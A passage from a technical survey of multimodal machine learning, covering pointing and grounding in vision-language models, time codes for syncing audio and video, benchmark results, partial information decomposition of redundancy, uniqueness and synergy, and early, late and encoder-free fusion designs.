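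Developers can also train the weights directly, which turns attention into explicit alignment. *MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that points at things in pictures. The model produces a special pointing token and uses the formula above, with $d = 512$, to score that token's query against the keys of all image tokens. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the weight on the correct token. In use, the model picks the token with the highest weight, so the weights show what it selected, though not why. That token covers 28 by 28 pixels. A second step selects one of its four quarters, and a third selects one of nine positions within the quarter, which locates the point to within about 5 pixels. Most other models write coordinates as text, which takes eight tokens per point instead of three and requires the model to learn a coordinate system. With the same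 data and training procedure, pointing tokens scored two percentage points higher than text coordinates on one pointing benchmark and four higher on another.

### Keeping sound and video in step

The attention formula ignores order, since shuffling the regions leaves the output unchanged, so models add position codes. Rotary position embedding, a common kind, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If two vectors point the same way and are rotated by $m\theta$ and $n\theta$, the cosine between them becomes $\cos((m-n)\theta)$, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. Real models use many values of $\theta$, which makes some parts of the vector sensitive to small distances and others to large ones.

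For video, each token needs a time as well as a row and a column. A code with only rows and columns would treat all frames as simultaneous, as *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) points out, and would have no sensible place for sound. Numbering tokens by elapsed time solves both problems. In Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), one step of the time code lasts 80 milliseconds, about as much sound as one audio token covers. A frame shown at 2.0 seconds gets time number 25, and so does the slice of sound that starts then, so the rotation for time leaves the score between them unchanged.

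The order of the tokens can help too. Qwen2.5-Omni cut both streams into two-second chunks. Its successor relies on the time numbers instead, which makes it easier to process live input of any length. The model in *When Does Sharing Work?* splits eight video frames into four segments and interleaves them with four segments of sound. But interleaving isn't necessary. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025) places all the frames of a two-minute video before all of its sound, and only the time numbers link the two.

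Clock-based numbers work less well in long videos. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose time steps last 160 milliseconds. At one frame per second, a 400-second video has 400 frames spread over 2,500 time numbers, and the Qwen team found that such sparse numbering weakened the model's grasp of distant events. The numbering also required training videos at many frame rates. The team instead wrote the time in seconds, as ordinary text, before each slice of video and at random intervals in audio, which makes the sequence slightly longer. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice between time codes and written times in other recent models. It also describes MiniCPM-o 4.5, which places its own speech on the same timeline as its inputs so that it can start talking when something changes on screen.

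The choice of code matters only moderately. *OmniVinci* (2025) compared several codes on the same model. The best, a rotary code based on absolute time, averaged 50.25, while a learned table with one vector per moment averaged 47.30, slightly below the baseline.

### Whether models know what happened when

A model can receive accurate times and still not use them. Wen and colleagues took videos of falls and crashes, shifted the soundtrack, and asked models whether the sound and picture were synchronised. Qwen3-Omni was right on 100% of the unaltered videos but only 1.4% of the shifted ones, because it called almost everything synchronised. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less biased but unreliable, with 54.9% accuracy on the unaltered videos and 46.5% on the shifted ones. Training Qwen3-Omni on shifted examples, mixed with ordinary video data, raised its accuracy on a synchronisation test from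 34.3% to 83.1%. On a test from another source, its accuracy rose only from 36.8% to 56.4%, so part of what it learned was specific to the training material.

*AVTrace* (Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on a similar question. Of its 1,000 test clips, 556 were out of step, so always answering "out of step" would give an accuracy of 0.556. All five models scored lower. Two take in only the first 30 seconds of a clip, which is a handicap when the typical clip lasts 50, but the other three received far more and still scored below 0.556.

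Xu and colleagues tested a more practical skill, knowing which scene accompanies which words. They chose 100 videos with four spoken phrases each and asked which of four scenes was visible during a phrase. Then they made three altered versions of every video by swapping stretches of sound, stretches of picture, or both together. The right answer changes in the first two versions and stays the same in the third. A model passes on a phrase only if it answers correctly for all four versions of the video. Random guessing would pass 0.4% of the time. A model that always assumed the original pairing would get half the individual questions right but never pass.

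| Model | As released | After training on answers only | After training on answers and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 0.50% | 6.00% | 16.50% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.25% | 11.00% | 20.75% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 13.25% | 34.00% | 62.50% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 35.50% | 57.25% | 62.25% |

A simple linear probe could recover how much time had passed from Qwen3-Omni's internal states for both sound and picture, so the timing information was present. But the states of simultaneous sound and picture hardly resembled each other, and the resemblance weakened towards the last layers. Xu and colleagues blame the training questions, most of which a model can answer from the general content of a video or from one modality alone. Their method, SyncRA, adds a contrastive loss that pulls together the states of sound and picture from the same moment and pushes apart those from different moments of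 the same video. It also raised average accuracy on all 20 combinations of four models and five ordinary video benchmarks. However, extra training without the correct pairings produced up to 73% of that gain, so the swap test is better evidence that the models learned timing.

Models also have trouble saying when an event happens. The usual score is temporal overlap, which is the time the predicted and correct intervals share divided by the time from the earlier start to the later end. If the correct interval is 10 to 20 seconds and the model predicts 15 to 25, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Zhang and colleagues found that models could describe an event well and still time it badly, and they warn against using description quality as a substitute for overlap. After additional training, a small model, Gemma4-E4B, beat all five original systems at timing the start of a sound.

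### How well models point to objects

For objects, the corresponding score is the overlap of two boxes, their shared area divided by the total area they cover. Benchmarks often count a box as correct when the overlap is at least 0.5. This is lenient, since a box 100 pixels wide can lie 33 pixels to one side and still pass. At 0.95, the same box must be off by less than 3 pixels. One comparison in *GroundingPI* (2026) used a score out of 100 that combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its boxes are right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.2 at the 0.5 threshold and 2.7 at 0.95. A specialised detector scored only 4.1 at 0.95, so the weakness is not limited to language models.

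Models do much better at clicking, which requires only a point inside the target. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 93.17% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether models can locate buttons and labels in screenshots of professional software. The best fully open model in March 2026, a version of MolmoPoint, scored 61.1%. Finer targets are harder. In *PointerBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 97.6% of spreadsheet tasks but 69.6% of text tasks, and averaged 83.2% over all three parts of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 3.1%, mainly because it gave coordinates in the wrong format, so its score is a poor measure of its ability to locate targets.

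Models also have trouble finding a target on a screen when the instruction describes it by its position. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, found 31–32% of such targets. Human annotators scored 96.9%, but on the easier task of choosing between two candidates.

Photographs show a similar pattern. Recent models exceed 90% on RefCOCO, an older set of short descriptions such as "the vase on the right". Li, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected that models were often just matching the object's name, so for *GroundingME* they collected 1,005 harder cases, with a median description of 40 words and often five or more objects of the same kind in the picture. The best of 25 models, the largest Qwen3-VL, scored 45.1%. On PointBench, which covers pointing in photographs, Clark and colleagues report a score of 89.1 for humans and 70.7 for their own model. The four-billion-parameter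 version of *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) scores 71.9 on a benchmark also called PointBench, although the scoring may differ.

### What has become of the survey's three difficulties

The survey named three difficulties: few annotated datasets, no obvious similarity measure, and parts with several counterparts or none. The shortage of data has eased most, because programs can now produce the annotations. Clark and colleagues had a language model write the code for imitation screens. The code determines where every element appears, so the positions were known without manual annotation. This gave them 36,000 screenshots with 2 million marked points and over 10 million instructions. Timing can also provide labels. When researchers shift a soundtrack by two seconds, they know the right answer, and SyncRA needs only the recording's own timing. Annotation is still weak for ordinary video. *TimeLens* (2025)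 found many wrong timestamps and poorly worded queries in the popular benchmarks for finding moments, and its developers annotated three of them again by hand. In AVTrace, Qwen3-Omni helped to produce the reference answers and was also one of the five models under test, and Zhang and colleagues did not estimate how much this favoured it.

Models now learn to measure similarity instead of following hand-made rules. Contrastive training provides a measure for whole items, and the dot product of query and key provides one for parts. The dot product works well for matching a phrase to an image patch, but less well for matching sound to picture. After training on answers only, Qwen3-Omni's last layer matched a stretch of sound to the picture from the same moment 3.44% of the time, and SyncRA raised this to 31.06%. But sound and picture from the same moment may have little to do with each other,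 as when a narrator talks over a landscape. SyncRA still treats them as a match, so it teaches the model to match things that happen at the same time, even if they don't share a meaning.

Models now do much better when a part of one signal has several counterparts in the other than when it has none. MolmoPoint marks one point after another until it selects a "no more points" option. Before Clark and colleagues added that option, the model sometimes produced far too many points, because the attention weights always sum to 1 and some patch always had the highest weight. Counting is a strict test of whether a model has found every counterpart. WeVisOne-VL, which draws a box around each object and counts the boxes, gave the exact number for 89.6% of test photographs in one benchmark but 40.4% in another with mixed objects. The best Qwen model in the comparison was exact for 7.0% on the mixed-object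 benchmark.

When nothing in the picture fits the description, most models point at something anyway. Dynamic time warping has the same defect because it must match every element. Li and colleagues included 201 descriptions with a subtle error, such as a wrong detail about an object's appearance, and most of their models rejected none of them. They suspected this was because the training data rarely contained descriptions without a target. When they added such examples to the training of one small model, its rejection rate rose from 0% to 27.9%. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) still calls the problem central and unresolved. Among the small open models in the *WeVisOne-VL* comparison, general ones rejected at most 22.5% of the descriptions that matched nothing in one benchmark, and two built specifically to locate objects rejected under 1%. WeVisOne-VL rejected 67.4%, but on a second benchmark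 it drew a box for nearly half of such descriptions.

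## Redundancy, uniqueness and synergy: what a second modality adds

Lip images improved speech recognition mainly in noise, so Baltrušaitis and colleagues call them supplementary rather than complementary. A supplementary signal repeats information from the first signal, which makes a system more robust but does not improve its results in good conditions, while a complementary signal adds information the first one lacks. These terms do not distinguish information that the second signal holds by itself from information that appears only when a system combines the two, as "da-da" does in the McGurk effect.

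### Splitting the information into four parts

Information theory measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. The result of a fair coin toss resolves 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between an input $X$ and an answer $Y$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

In 2010 Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition, which splits what two inputs reveal about an answer into four parts. Redundancy $R$ is information that either input provides. Uniqueness, $U_1$ or $U_2$, is information that only one of them provides, and synergy $S$ appears only when both are known. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, applied the idea to multimodal data. (Their first author, Paul Pu Liang, also led the 2022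 regrouping.) The parts satisfy three equations. Together the two inputs provide all four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

Each input alone provides the redundancy and its own uniqueness:

$$I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1\quad\text{and}\quad I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2$$

Suppose a speaker says "ma" or "na" with equal probability, and either the recording or the lips are enough to tell which. Each input then gives 1 bit, and so do the two together. Subtracting the third equation from the first leaves $U_1+S=0$. Neither term can be negative, so both are 0, and by the same reasoning so is $U_2$. The whole bit is redundant, so adding a camera to the microphone gives no more information about the syllable.

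Now suppose that noise makes the microphone register the wrong consonant 11% of the time. The sound then gives only 0.5 bits, while the lips still give 1, so $R=0.5$, $U_2=0.5$ and the other terms are zero. Noise has turned half of the shared information into information that only the lips carry, which is why lip images help mainly in noise. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) deliberately strengthens redundancy to protect vision-language models against ambiguous or corrupted inputs.

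The opposite extreme is the exclusive-or. Two independent fair bits are the inputs, and the answer is 1 if they differ:

| First bit | Second bit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit is, so the first bit alone gives no information about the answer, and neither does the second. Together they determine the answer. Redundancy and both kinds of uniqueness are therefore 0, and synergy is 1 bit.

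Sarcasm can work this way. Suppose a speaker's words and tone are each positive or negative, and the speaker is sincere when the two match and sarcastic when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, this is the exclusive-or. Real sarcasm is less tidy, because some remarks are so exaggerated that the words alone reveal the sarcasm. Liang's example of redundancy is someone who smiles while telling an obviously funny joke.

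### Why redundancy needs a definition

The examples so far needed only the equations and the rule that no part is negative. Usually that is not enough, because three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Suppose the answer is 1 only if both bits are 1 (a logical "and"). Each bit alone gives 0.31 bits of information, and the two together give 0.81. If redundancy is 0, each input has 0.31 bits of uniqueness and synergy is 0.19. If redundancy is 0.31, uniqueness is 0 and synergy is 0.50. Any redundancy between 0 and 0.31 also satisfies the equations. They determine the difference between redundancy and synergy, but not the amount of either. Some older measures gave only this difference, so a task with a lot of both could get the same score as a task with neither.

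Liang, Cheng and colleagues adopted a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed in 2014:

$$R=\max_{q\in\Delta_p}I_q(X_1;X_2;Y),\qquad S=T_p-\min_{q\in\Delta_p}T_q$$

Here $T$ is the total information that the two inputs give about the answer, and $I(X_1;X_2;Y)$ stands for $I(X_1;X_2)-I(X_1;X_2|Y)$. The subscripts show which distribution each quantity is computed from. The true distribution is $p$, and $\Delta_p$ contains every distribution $q$ in which each input has the same joint distribution with the answer as under $p$, though the inputs may be combined differently with each other. The idea behind these definitions is that redundancy and uniqueness should depend only on what each input reveals about the answer separately. Synergy is then the information about the answer that the real combinations of inputs add beyond the least informative combinations in $\Delta_p$.

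In the "and" example, the least informative arrangement makes the two bits always equal. Half of the time both are 0 and the answer is 0, a quarter of the time both are 1 and the answer is 0, and a quarter of the time both are 1 and the answer is 1. Each bit still relates to the answer as before, but the second now adds nothing to the first, so together they give 0.31 bits of information about the answer. Synergy is therefore 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits, and redundancy is 0.31 bits.

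### Estimates for real data

Photographs and recordings can take far too many values to list their probabilities, so Liang, Cheng and colleagues built two estimators. One sorts the inputs into clusters and solves the problem exactly for those. The other trains a neural network to find the best $q$ from small batches of data. Both estimators were exact on the bit examples but less accurate on larger artificial datasets with known answers. On data with 0.56 bits of pure synergy, their estimates were only 0.14 and 0.15 bits, and they showed some redundancy that was not there. Both still identified the largest part correctly. The figures in the table, in bits, are therefore more useful for comparing the parts within a dataset than as absolute amounts.

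| Dataset and task | Redundancy | Uniqueness (both inputs added) | Synergy | Synergy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, questions about artificial scenes | 0.55 | 0.48 | 5.16 | 83% |
| VQA 2.0, questions about photographs | 0.79 | 0.87 | 4.92 | 75% |
| MUStARD, sarcasm in video | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 65% |
| UR-FUNNY, humour in video | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 50% |
| AV-MNIST, digits from image and sound | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 7% |
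| MOSEI, sentiment in video | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 5% |
| MIMIC, medical records | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 4% |

Question answering has the most synergy because the answer usually depends on both the question and the picture. VQA 2.0 reinforces this by pairing the same question with different images. In the sentiment data, by contrast, the words alone account for 0.49 of the 0.82 bits.

As a check, three people rated the redundancy, uniqueness and synergy of each of 50 items from six of these datasets. Liang, Cheng and colleagues scaled the ratings to the same total as the estimates, so the comparison covers only the proportions. The ratings and estimates had the same largest part for four datasets, but not for humour and sarcasm. For sarcasm, the raters gave the words alone slightly more weight (0.17) than synergy (0.16), and on these two parts they agreed with one another no better than chance.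 The evidence that real examples of sarcasm mostly depend on synergy is weak, although sarcasm illustrates the idea well.

The decomposition also indicates how much performance will drop when an input is missing. Across trained models, the drop correlated at 0.8 with the uniqueness of the missing input. Where that uniqueness was close to zero, the drop still correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01). A model can therefore lose a merely redundant modality with little harm, but not a synergistic one. In data on 479 patients with a type of brain tumour, only genetic measurements had appreciable information about the outcome (0.06 bits unique to them). In 209 patients with pancreatic cancer, genes and microscope images together had 0.15 bits of synergy, more than either had alone, and models that combined the two predicted better.

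### Single items, model answers and a third input

These estimates describe whole datasets, but a dataset can mix very different items. In *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, Yang, Wang and Hu (2025) computed values for individual videos with sound and averaged them by category. Playing the organ and playing the bagpipes had the highest redundancy, because a viewer can recognise each instrument by sight or by sound. Shovelling snow depended most on the picture, and blowing one's nose depended most on the sound. Ripping paper and tickling had the most synergy.

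To get values for single items, Yang and colleagues had to define redundancy differently. They start from the surprisal of an input, $h(x)=-\log p(x)$, which is larger the rarer the input is, and set

$$r=\min\big(h(x_1),h(x_2)\big)-\min\big(h(x_1|y),h(x_2|y)\big)$$

The two definitions agree on the exclusive-or but differ in other cases. Suppose someone tosses two coins, each input shows one of them, and the answer is the pair of results. Under the definition of Liang, Cheng and colleagues, each input has 1 bit of uniqueness, as one would expect. Under the new definition, uniqueness is 0 and there is 1 bit each of redundancy and synergy, because the formula compares how much the inputs reveal without accounting for whether they reveal the same thing. Estimates on real data can also differ. On the humour dataset, Yang and colleagues estimated 0.24 units of synergy, while the earlier neural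 estimator gave 0.06.

Researchers have also decomposed the answers that models give instead of the correct ones. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, ran 26 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks with the full input, then with noise in place of the image, then with noise in place of the text. On a benchmark of general visual reasoning and one that tests whether models invent objects, models with more synergy were more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.75. On the other two, the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.43. One of these tests medical knowledge, and combining image and text cannot supply facts the model never learned. Since the method uses no correct answers, high synergy shows only that image and text jointly determine the model's answer, which may still be wrong.

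The full decomposition has 4 parts for two inputs and 18 for three. In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this complexity by treating the written question as fixed and decomposing only what video and sound contribute. They tested three models on questions about music videos that were meant to require both. For the larger Qwen2.5-Omni, 1.42 units of information were unique to the picture, 0.65 were unique to the sound, and 0.32 were synergy. The model answered 62% of these questions correctly with sound and 58% without it. Synergy may be low partly because many of the questions do not require the sound, but the decomposition cannot separate that from a weakness of the model.

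### When two modalities provably beat one

In principle a second modality never hurts. The first two equations show that it adds $U_2+S$ to the information from the first modality, and neither term is negative. But a real system learns from a limited number of examples, and every extra input gives it more to fit.

Huang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, studied models that encode all inputs into a shared representation and predict from that. They compared a set of modalities $M$ with a smaller set $N$ drawn from it, and derived a rule for when to use the larger one:

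$$\hat L_N-\hat L_M\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{C_M}{m}}-\sqrt{\frac{C_N}{m}}$$

The left side is the improvement in training loss from the extra modalities. The right side is the penalty for the more complex model, where $C$ measures complexity and $m$ is the number of training examples. The penalty shrinks as $m$ grows. The rule compares upper bounds on the error, so it is only a guide. Huang and colleagues proved a guarantee only for a linear case and left the general case open. Their analysis also assumes that training finds the best fit, which it often fails to do for real networks.

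Huang and colleagues tested the idea on recordings of acted emotions, where the model had to choose among six labels. With all 13,200 training examples, accuracy was 49.9% for text alone and 53.9% for text, sound and video together. With a thousandth of the data, about 13 examples, using all three gave 32.2%, less than text with sound or text with video, which scored 34.3% and 38.4% (not necessarily in that order). They write that using all three was also less accurate than using text alone when data were scarce, but in their reported results it never was.

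*A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (Lu, 2023) explains how training on two modalities can help a model that later receives only one. Suppose $y=\theta x$ and the answer is $z=\sin(1/y)$, where $\theta$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. A learner that sees $x=0.5$ and $y=0.2$ can divide to get $\theta=0.4$ from this single example. If it sees only $x$ and the answer, −0.96, it can't determine $\theta$, because 0.4 fits but so do about 0.45, about 0.18 and infinitely many smaller values, as the sine oscillates ever faster when $\theta$ shrinks. Once the learner knows $\theta$, it can compute $y$ from $x$ and no longer needs to see $y$.

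Lu identifies two conditions for this advantage: connection, meaning that a model can learn to predict one modality from the other, and heterogeneity, meaning that the task is easier with both than with one. Two identical modalities have a perfect connection but no heterogeneity. If one is pure noise, there is no connection. Where both conditions hold, Lu's upper bound on the error can be smaller by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples, and in one constructed case a learner with a single modality keeps making errors however much data it gets. Lu concedes that the examples are artificial. *When to Align, When to Predict* (2026) objects that such an analysis leaves out noise and irrelevant features that affect only one modality. For the narrower problem of learning which pairs of items are similar, *Quantifying Multimodal Capabilities* (2026) derives error bounds that favour several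 modalities "in the vast majority of cases".

### From information to a working model

Lu's sine example also shows a limit of the decomposition, which measures how much information the inputs contain but not how hard it is to extract. For any fixed $\theta$, $x$ alone determines the answer, so all the information is redundant and $y$ adds none, even though $y$ makes the problem learnable.

Models differ greatly in what they extract. When Liang, Cheng and colleagues trained ten kinds of model and decomposed their predictions, the models captured on average 0.41 bits of redundancy, 0.37 of uniqueness and 0.21 of synergy. For a new dataset, they found the artificial dataset with the closest proportions and recommended the three models that had done best on it. On six real datasets, the recommended models reached 95–100% of the best model's performance. Matching proportions is therefore a useful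 shortcut, although the differences in performance between models may be small anyway. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) argues that most of the performance may come from the parts that process each modality, and that complex methods of combining them add little. That is plausible for sentiment or medical records, where one input has most of the information, but much less so for visual question answering. Liang acknowledges that information theory "does not specify the ideal fusion function". A model that only adds up separate predictions from each input will fail on the exclusive-or, even though the inputs together contain the full bit of information about the answer.

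## Fusion: joining modalities to produce one answer

Whether a system can use synergy depends on where it combines its modalities. Fusion can predict a class ("happy" or "sad") or a number (how positive a review is). Baltrušaitis and colleagues note that a second signal can also keep a system working when the first is missing, for example when it must judge the emotion of someone who isn't speaking.

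### Early, late and hybrid fusion

Early fusion joins the modalities' features right after extraction, usually by concatenating the vectors, and a single model makes the prediction. In late fusion, each modality has its own model, and a rule combines the models' decisions. Hybrid fusion combines the output of an early-fusion model with the decisions of the separate models.

Suppose a speaker says either "ba" or "da". A sound classifier gives "ba" a probability of 0.9, and a lip classifier gives it 0.2. The simplest form of late fusion averages the two, which gives 0.55 and a narrow decision for "ba". Another rule multiplies the probabilities for each syllable and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

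$$P(\text{ba})=\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}=\frac{0.18}{0.26}\approx0.69$$

Multiplying is correct if the two syllables are equally common and the classifiers' errors are independent for any given syllable. Agreement counts as further evidence, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 combine to 0.97, whereas their average is 0.85. If the classifiers share a source of error, such as a speaker who mumbles, multiplying counts the same evidence twice and gives too high a probability.

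Neither rule allows for noise. In a loud street the sound should get less weight, say 0.2 against 0.8 for the lips. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, and the answer changes to "da". Raising the probabilities to the powers 0.2 and 0.8 before multiplying also gives 0.34. With averaging, the answer changes once the weight of the sound falls below about 0.43. A classifier trained on clean recordings may still give 0.9 in the street, so the system needs a separate estimate of the noise. Baltrušaitis and colleagues list methods that set the weights from measured noise, and a speech recogniser that adjusts them continuously.

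Late fusion is convenient because each modality can have the kind of model that suits it. If the camera fails, the system can use the sound classifier alone. Developers can also train the classifiers on separate datasets, without matched recordings. The rule that combines the decisions can produce an answer that neither classifier ranks first. If the sound classifier gives "ba", "da" and "ga" probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and the lip classifier gives them 0.02, 0.28 and 0.70, multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives "da" 0.74. This resembles the McGurk effect, but it happens only because both classifiers rank "da" second.

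Late fusion cannot solve the exclusive-or, in which the answer is 1 only if two bits differ. Let one model turn the first bit $a$ into a score $f(a)$, let another turn the second bit $b$ into $g(b)$, and let the system answer 1 when the sum is positive. It then needs

$$f(0)+g(1)>0,\quad f(1)+g(0)>0,\quad f(0)+g(0)\le0,\quad f(1)+g(1)\le0$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that the four numbers have a positive sum, while adding the last two shows that the same sum is zero or negative, so no $f$ and $g$ can satisfy all four conditions. Weights don't help, because they only rescale $f$ and $g$. Multiplying instead of adding doesn't help either, because logarithms turn products into sums. A more complicated rule would also fail if each model reports the probability of the answer, since seeing a single fair bit always leaves that probability at 0.5.

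Concatenating the two bits isn't enough, because a linear classifier also adds one term for each bit. The model needs a nonlinear step that receives both bits. A network with two such units can compute $h_1=\max(0,a+b)$ and $h_2=\max(0,a+b-1)$ and then output $h_1-2h_2$, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases. A hybrid system that averages this network's prediction with the two separate models' predictions of 0.5 gives the right answer a probability of 0.67. The network alone gives it a higher probability, but the hybrid can still use the separate models when an input is missing.

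Other methods build fusion into the model itself. Multiple kernel learning measures the similarity between examples separately for each modality and learns how to combine the measures. Its training always finds the best solution, but the method has to keep many training examples in memory and compare every new input with them. Neural networks fuse the inputs in a shared hidden layer and, according to Baltrušaitis and colleagues, can learn complex decision boundaries when they have enough data. The language models behind today's assistants extend this approach, because they can mix image and text in every layer.

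### How a language model takes in an image

A common design connects an image encoder to a language model through an adapter, also called a projector. *Sparse Shortcuts* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in LLaVA-1.5, an open model whose design many others have followed. The encoder, taken from CLIP, divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a grid of 576 patches and processes them through 24 layers. The adapter, a small network, converts the resulting 576 vectors to the size of the language model's embeddings. The language model then processes these vectors and the words of the question as one sequence, using attention to combine information from the image and the question.

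The developers keep the encoder fixed and train the rest of the system in two stages. They first train only the adapter, on about 558,000 captioned images, and then the adapter and the language model together, on 665,000 dialogues about images. This design keeps almost everything that the two large networks learned separately, so the system takes little compute to train. However, the encoder processes the picture without access to the question. It also passes on only its last layer, which mostly represents the overall content of the image, while earlier layers hold more texture and detail. The language model cannot recover a detail that is missing from the 576 vectors. When Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder along with the rest of their own system, the system's score rose from 63.6 to 65.7 on one set of questions about photographs and from 60.9 to 62.0 on questions about text in images.

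Cross-attention layers let a language model use an image without adding image tokens to the text sequence. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) inserted them between the layers of a pretrained language model. The queries come from the words, and the keys and values come from the image. With 100 text tokens and 576 image tokens, combining everything in one sequence requires up to 676², or about 457,000, comparisons in each attention calculation. Attention among the words plus cross-attention to the image requires 100² + 100 × 576, or 67,600. The original layers can stay unchanged, which preserves the model's language ability, but the new layers need training, and the image vectors do not change in response to the question. Zhang and colleagues add that designs of this kind often need very large datasets and learn slowly.

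A third option inserts image features at several depths. The image tokens still occupy positions in the language model's sequence, but at certain layers the system adds more encoder features to the vectors at those positions, so the sequence does not get longer. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL passes features from intermediate encoder layers to several early layers of its language model. Zhang and colleagues compared different arrangements on a 32-layer language model, without extra image resolution, and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks.

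| Where image features enter the language model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before the first layer only (LLaVA) | 63.0 |
| At 8 layers spread evenly, with early encoder layers feeding late language layers | 64.4 |
| At 24 points spread evenly, in the same order | 63.8 |
| At 8 of the lower layers | 63.8 |
| At 8 layers spread evenly, with early encoder layers feeding early language layers | 56.8 |
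| At the last 8 layers only | 34.2 |

The best arrangement gained 1.4 points, and some of that gain may come from its adapter, which has an attention step that LLaVA's lacks. The failures are more informative, since the score fell by almost half when the image entered only the last eight layers. This suggests that a language model needs many layers to use an image.

Inserting features this way also reduces the computation needed for higher resolution. The system enlarges the picture, cuts it into four parts and encodes these along with the original, which produces 2,880 vectors. Cross-attention condenses them to 576 before they enter the language model. This took 9.6 trillion operations, compared with 43.6 trillion for the full sequence, and raised the average score from 64.4 to 65.4.

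### Models without a separate encoder

Some recent models, such as Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, have no pretrained image encoder. A simple projection turns each patch of pixels into an embedding, and the language model learns to interpret the images itself. This avoids losing details that a separately trained encoder would discard, but the model can't build on what such an encoder has already learned. Meta's Chameleon (2024) uses a related approach, replacing each piece of an image with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The model can then generate images by predicting tokens, as it does with text, but the replacement loses information.

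To measure the cost of removing the encoder, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained two families of language models on the same data. One had a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder and the other had none. Each family had eleven sizes, with 71 million to 2.4 billion parameters active for any one token. They fitted a scaling law to the results, a formula that predicts the loss of larger training runs from smaller ones:

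$$L(C)=E+K\,C^{-\gamma}$$

$C$ is the amount of computation, $E$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. On text, the two curves nearly coincided. On data with images, the models without an encoder had a higher loss throughout, but their loss fell faster. At the largest $C$ in the fit, they needed about 1.6 times as much computation to match the loss of the models with an encoder.

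Chen and colleagues extrapolate that the curves will cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 1.2 × 10²² if developers train each model on five times more data than is optimal for its size. They estimate that Kimi K2.5, a flagship model from Moonshot AI, took roughly 10²⁵. The prediction assumes that the fitted curves hold well beyond the measured range and that the encoder stays the same size. It is also an average, and the gap varies widely by type of data. Science and mathematics problems, which consist mostly of text, symbols and simple diagrams, were already close to parity. Captions, screenshots and text in images, which depend more on fine perception, should reach it much later. An encoder may therefore remain useful for reading documents after it stops lowering the average loss.

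The models without an encoder also had an unusual loss curve on image data, which fell slowly at first and then sharply. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of attention on image tokens at layer 12 rose from 0.217 before the drop to 0.645 after it. Chen and colleagues suggest this happens because the training loss covers only the words, so image tokens receive a learning signal only when the words attend to them. At first the image tokens carry nothing useful, so they get little attention and improve slowly, a delay that a pretrained encoder avoids.

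### Three meanings of "early fusion"

The 2017 survey defines early fusion as joining features before any model has made a decision. By that definition, LLaVA fuses early, because its language model processes the image vectors and the words together before it answers. But An and colleagues call it late fusion. They use "early fusion" only for models that put every modality into one embedding space without separate encoders, and "mid-fusion" for models that inject encoder features into a joint network.

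"Early fusion" can also refer to the training schedule. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use "early fusion" to mean training on images and text from the first step, and "late fusion" to mean training on text alone before adding images. Their early-fusion models all have a pretrained encoder, so An and colleagues would not count them as early. Conversely, a developer could add raw pixel patches to a finished language model, which would be early fusion by architecture but late fusion by training schedule.

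Papers classify Kimi K2.5 as early, mid and late fusion. An and colleagues list it under mid-fusion. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites it as early fusion because its developers brought in images at the start of training. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of continuing to train a finished language model, which the paper calls late fusion. A result about "early fusion" is therefore hard to apply without knowing what the experiment changed. The rest of this section uses "early mixing" and "late mixing" to describe when in training the modalities are combined.

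### When to add images during training

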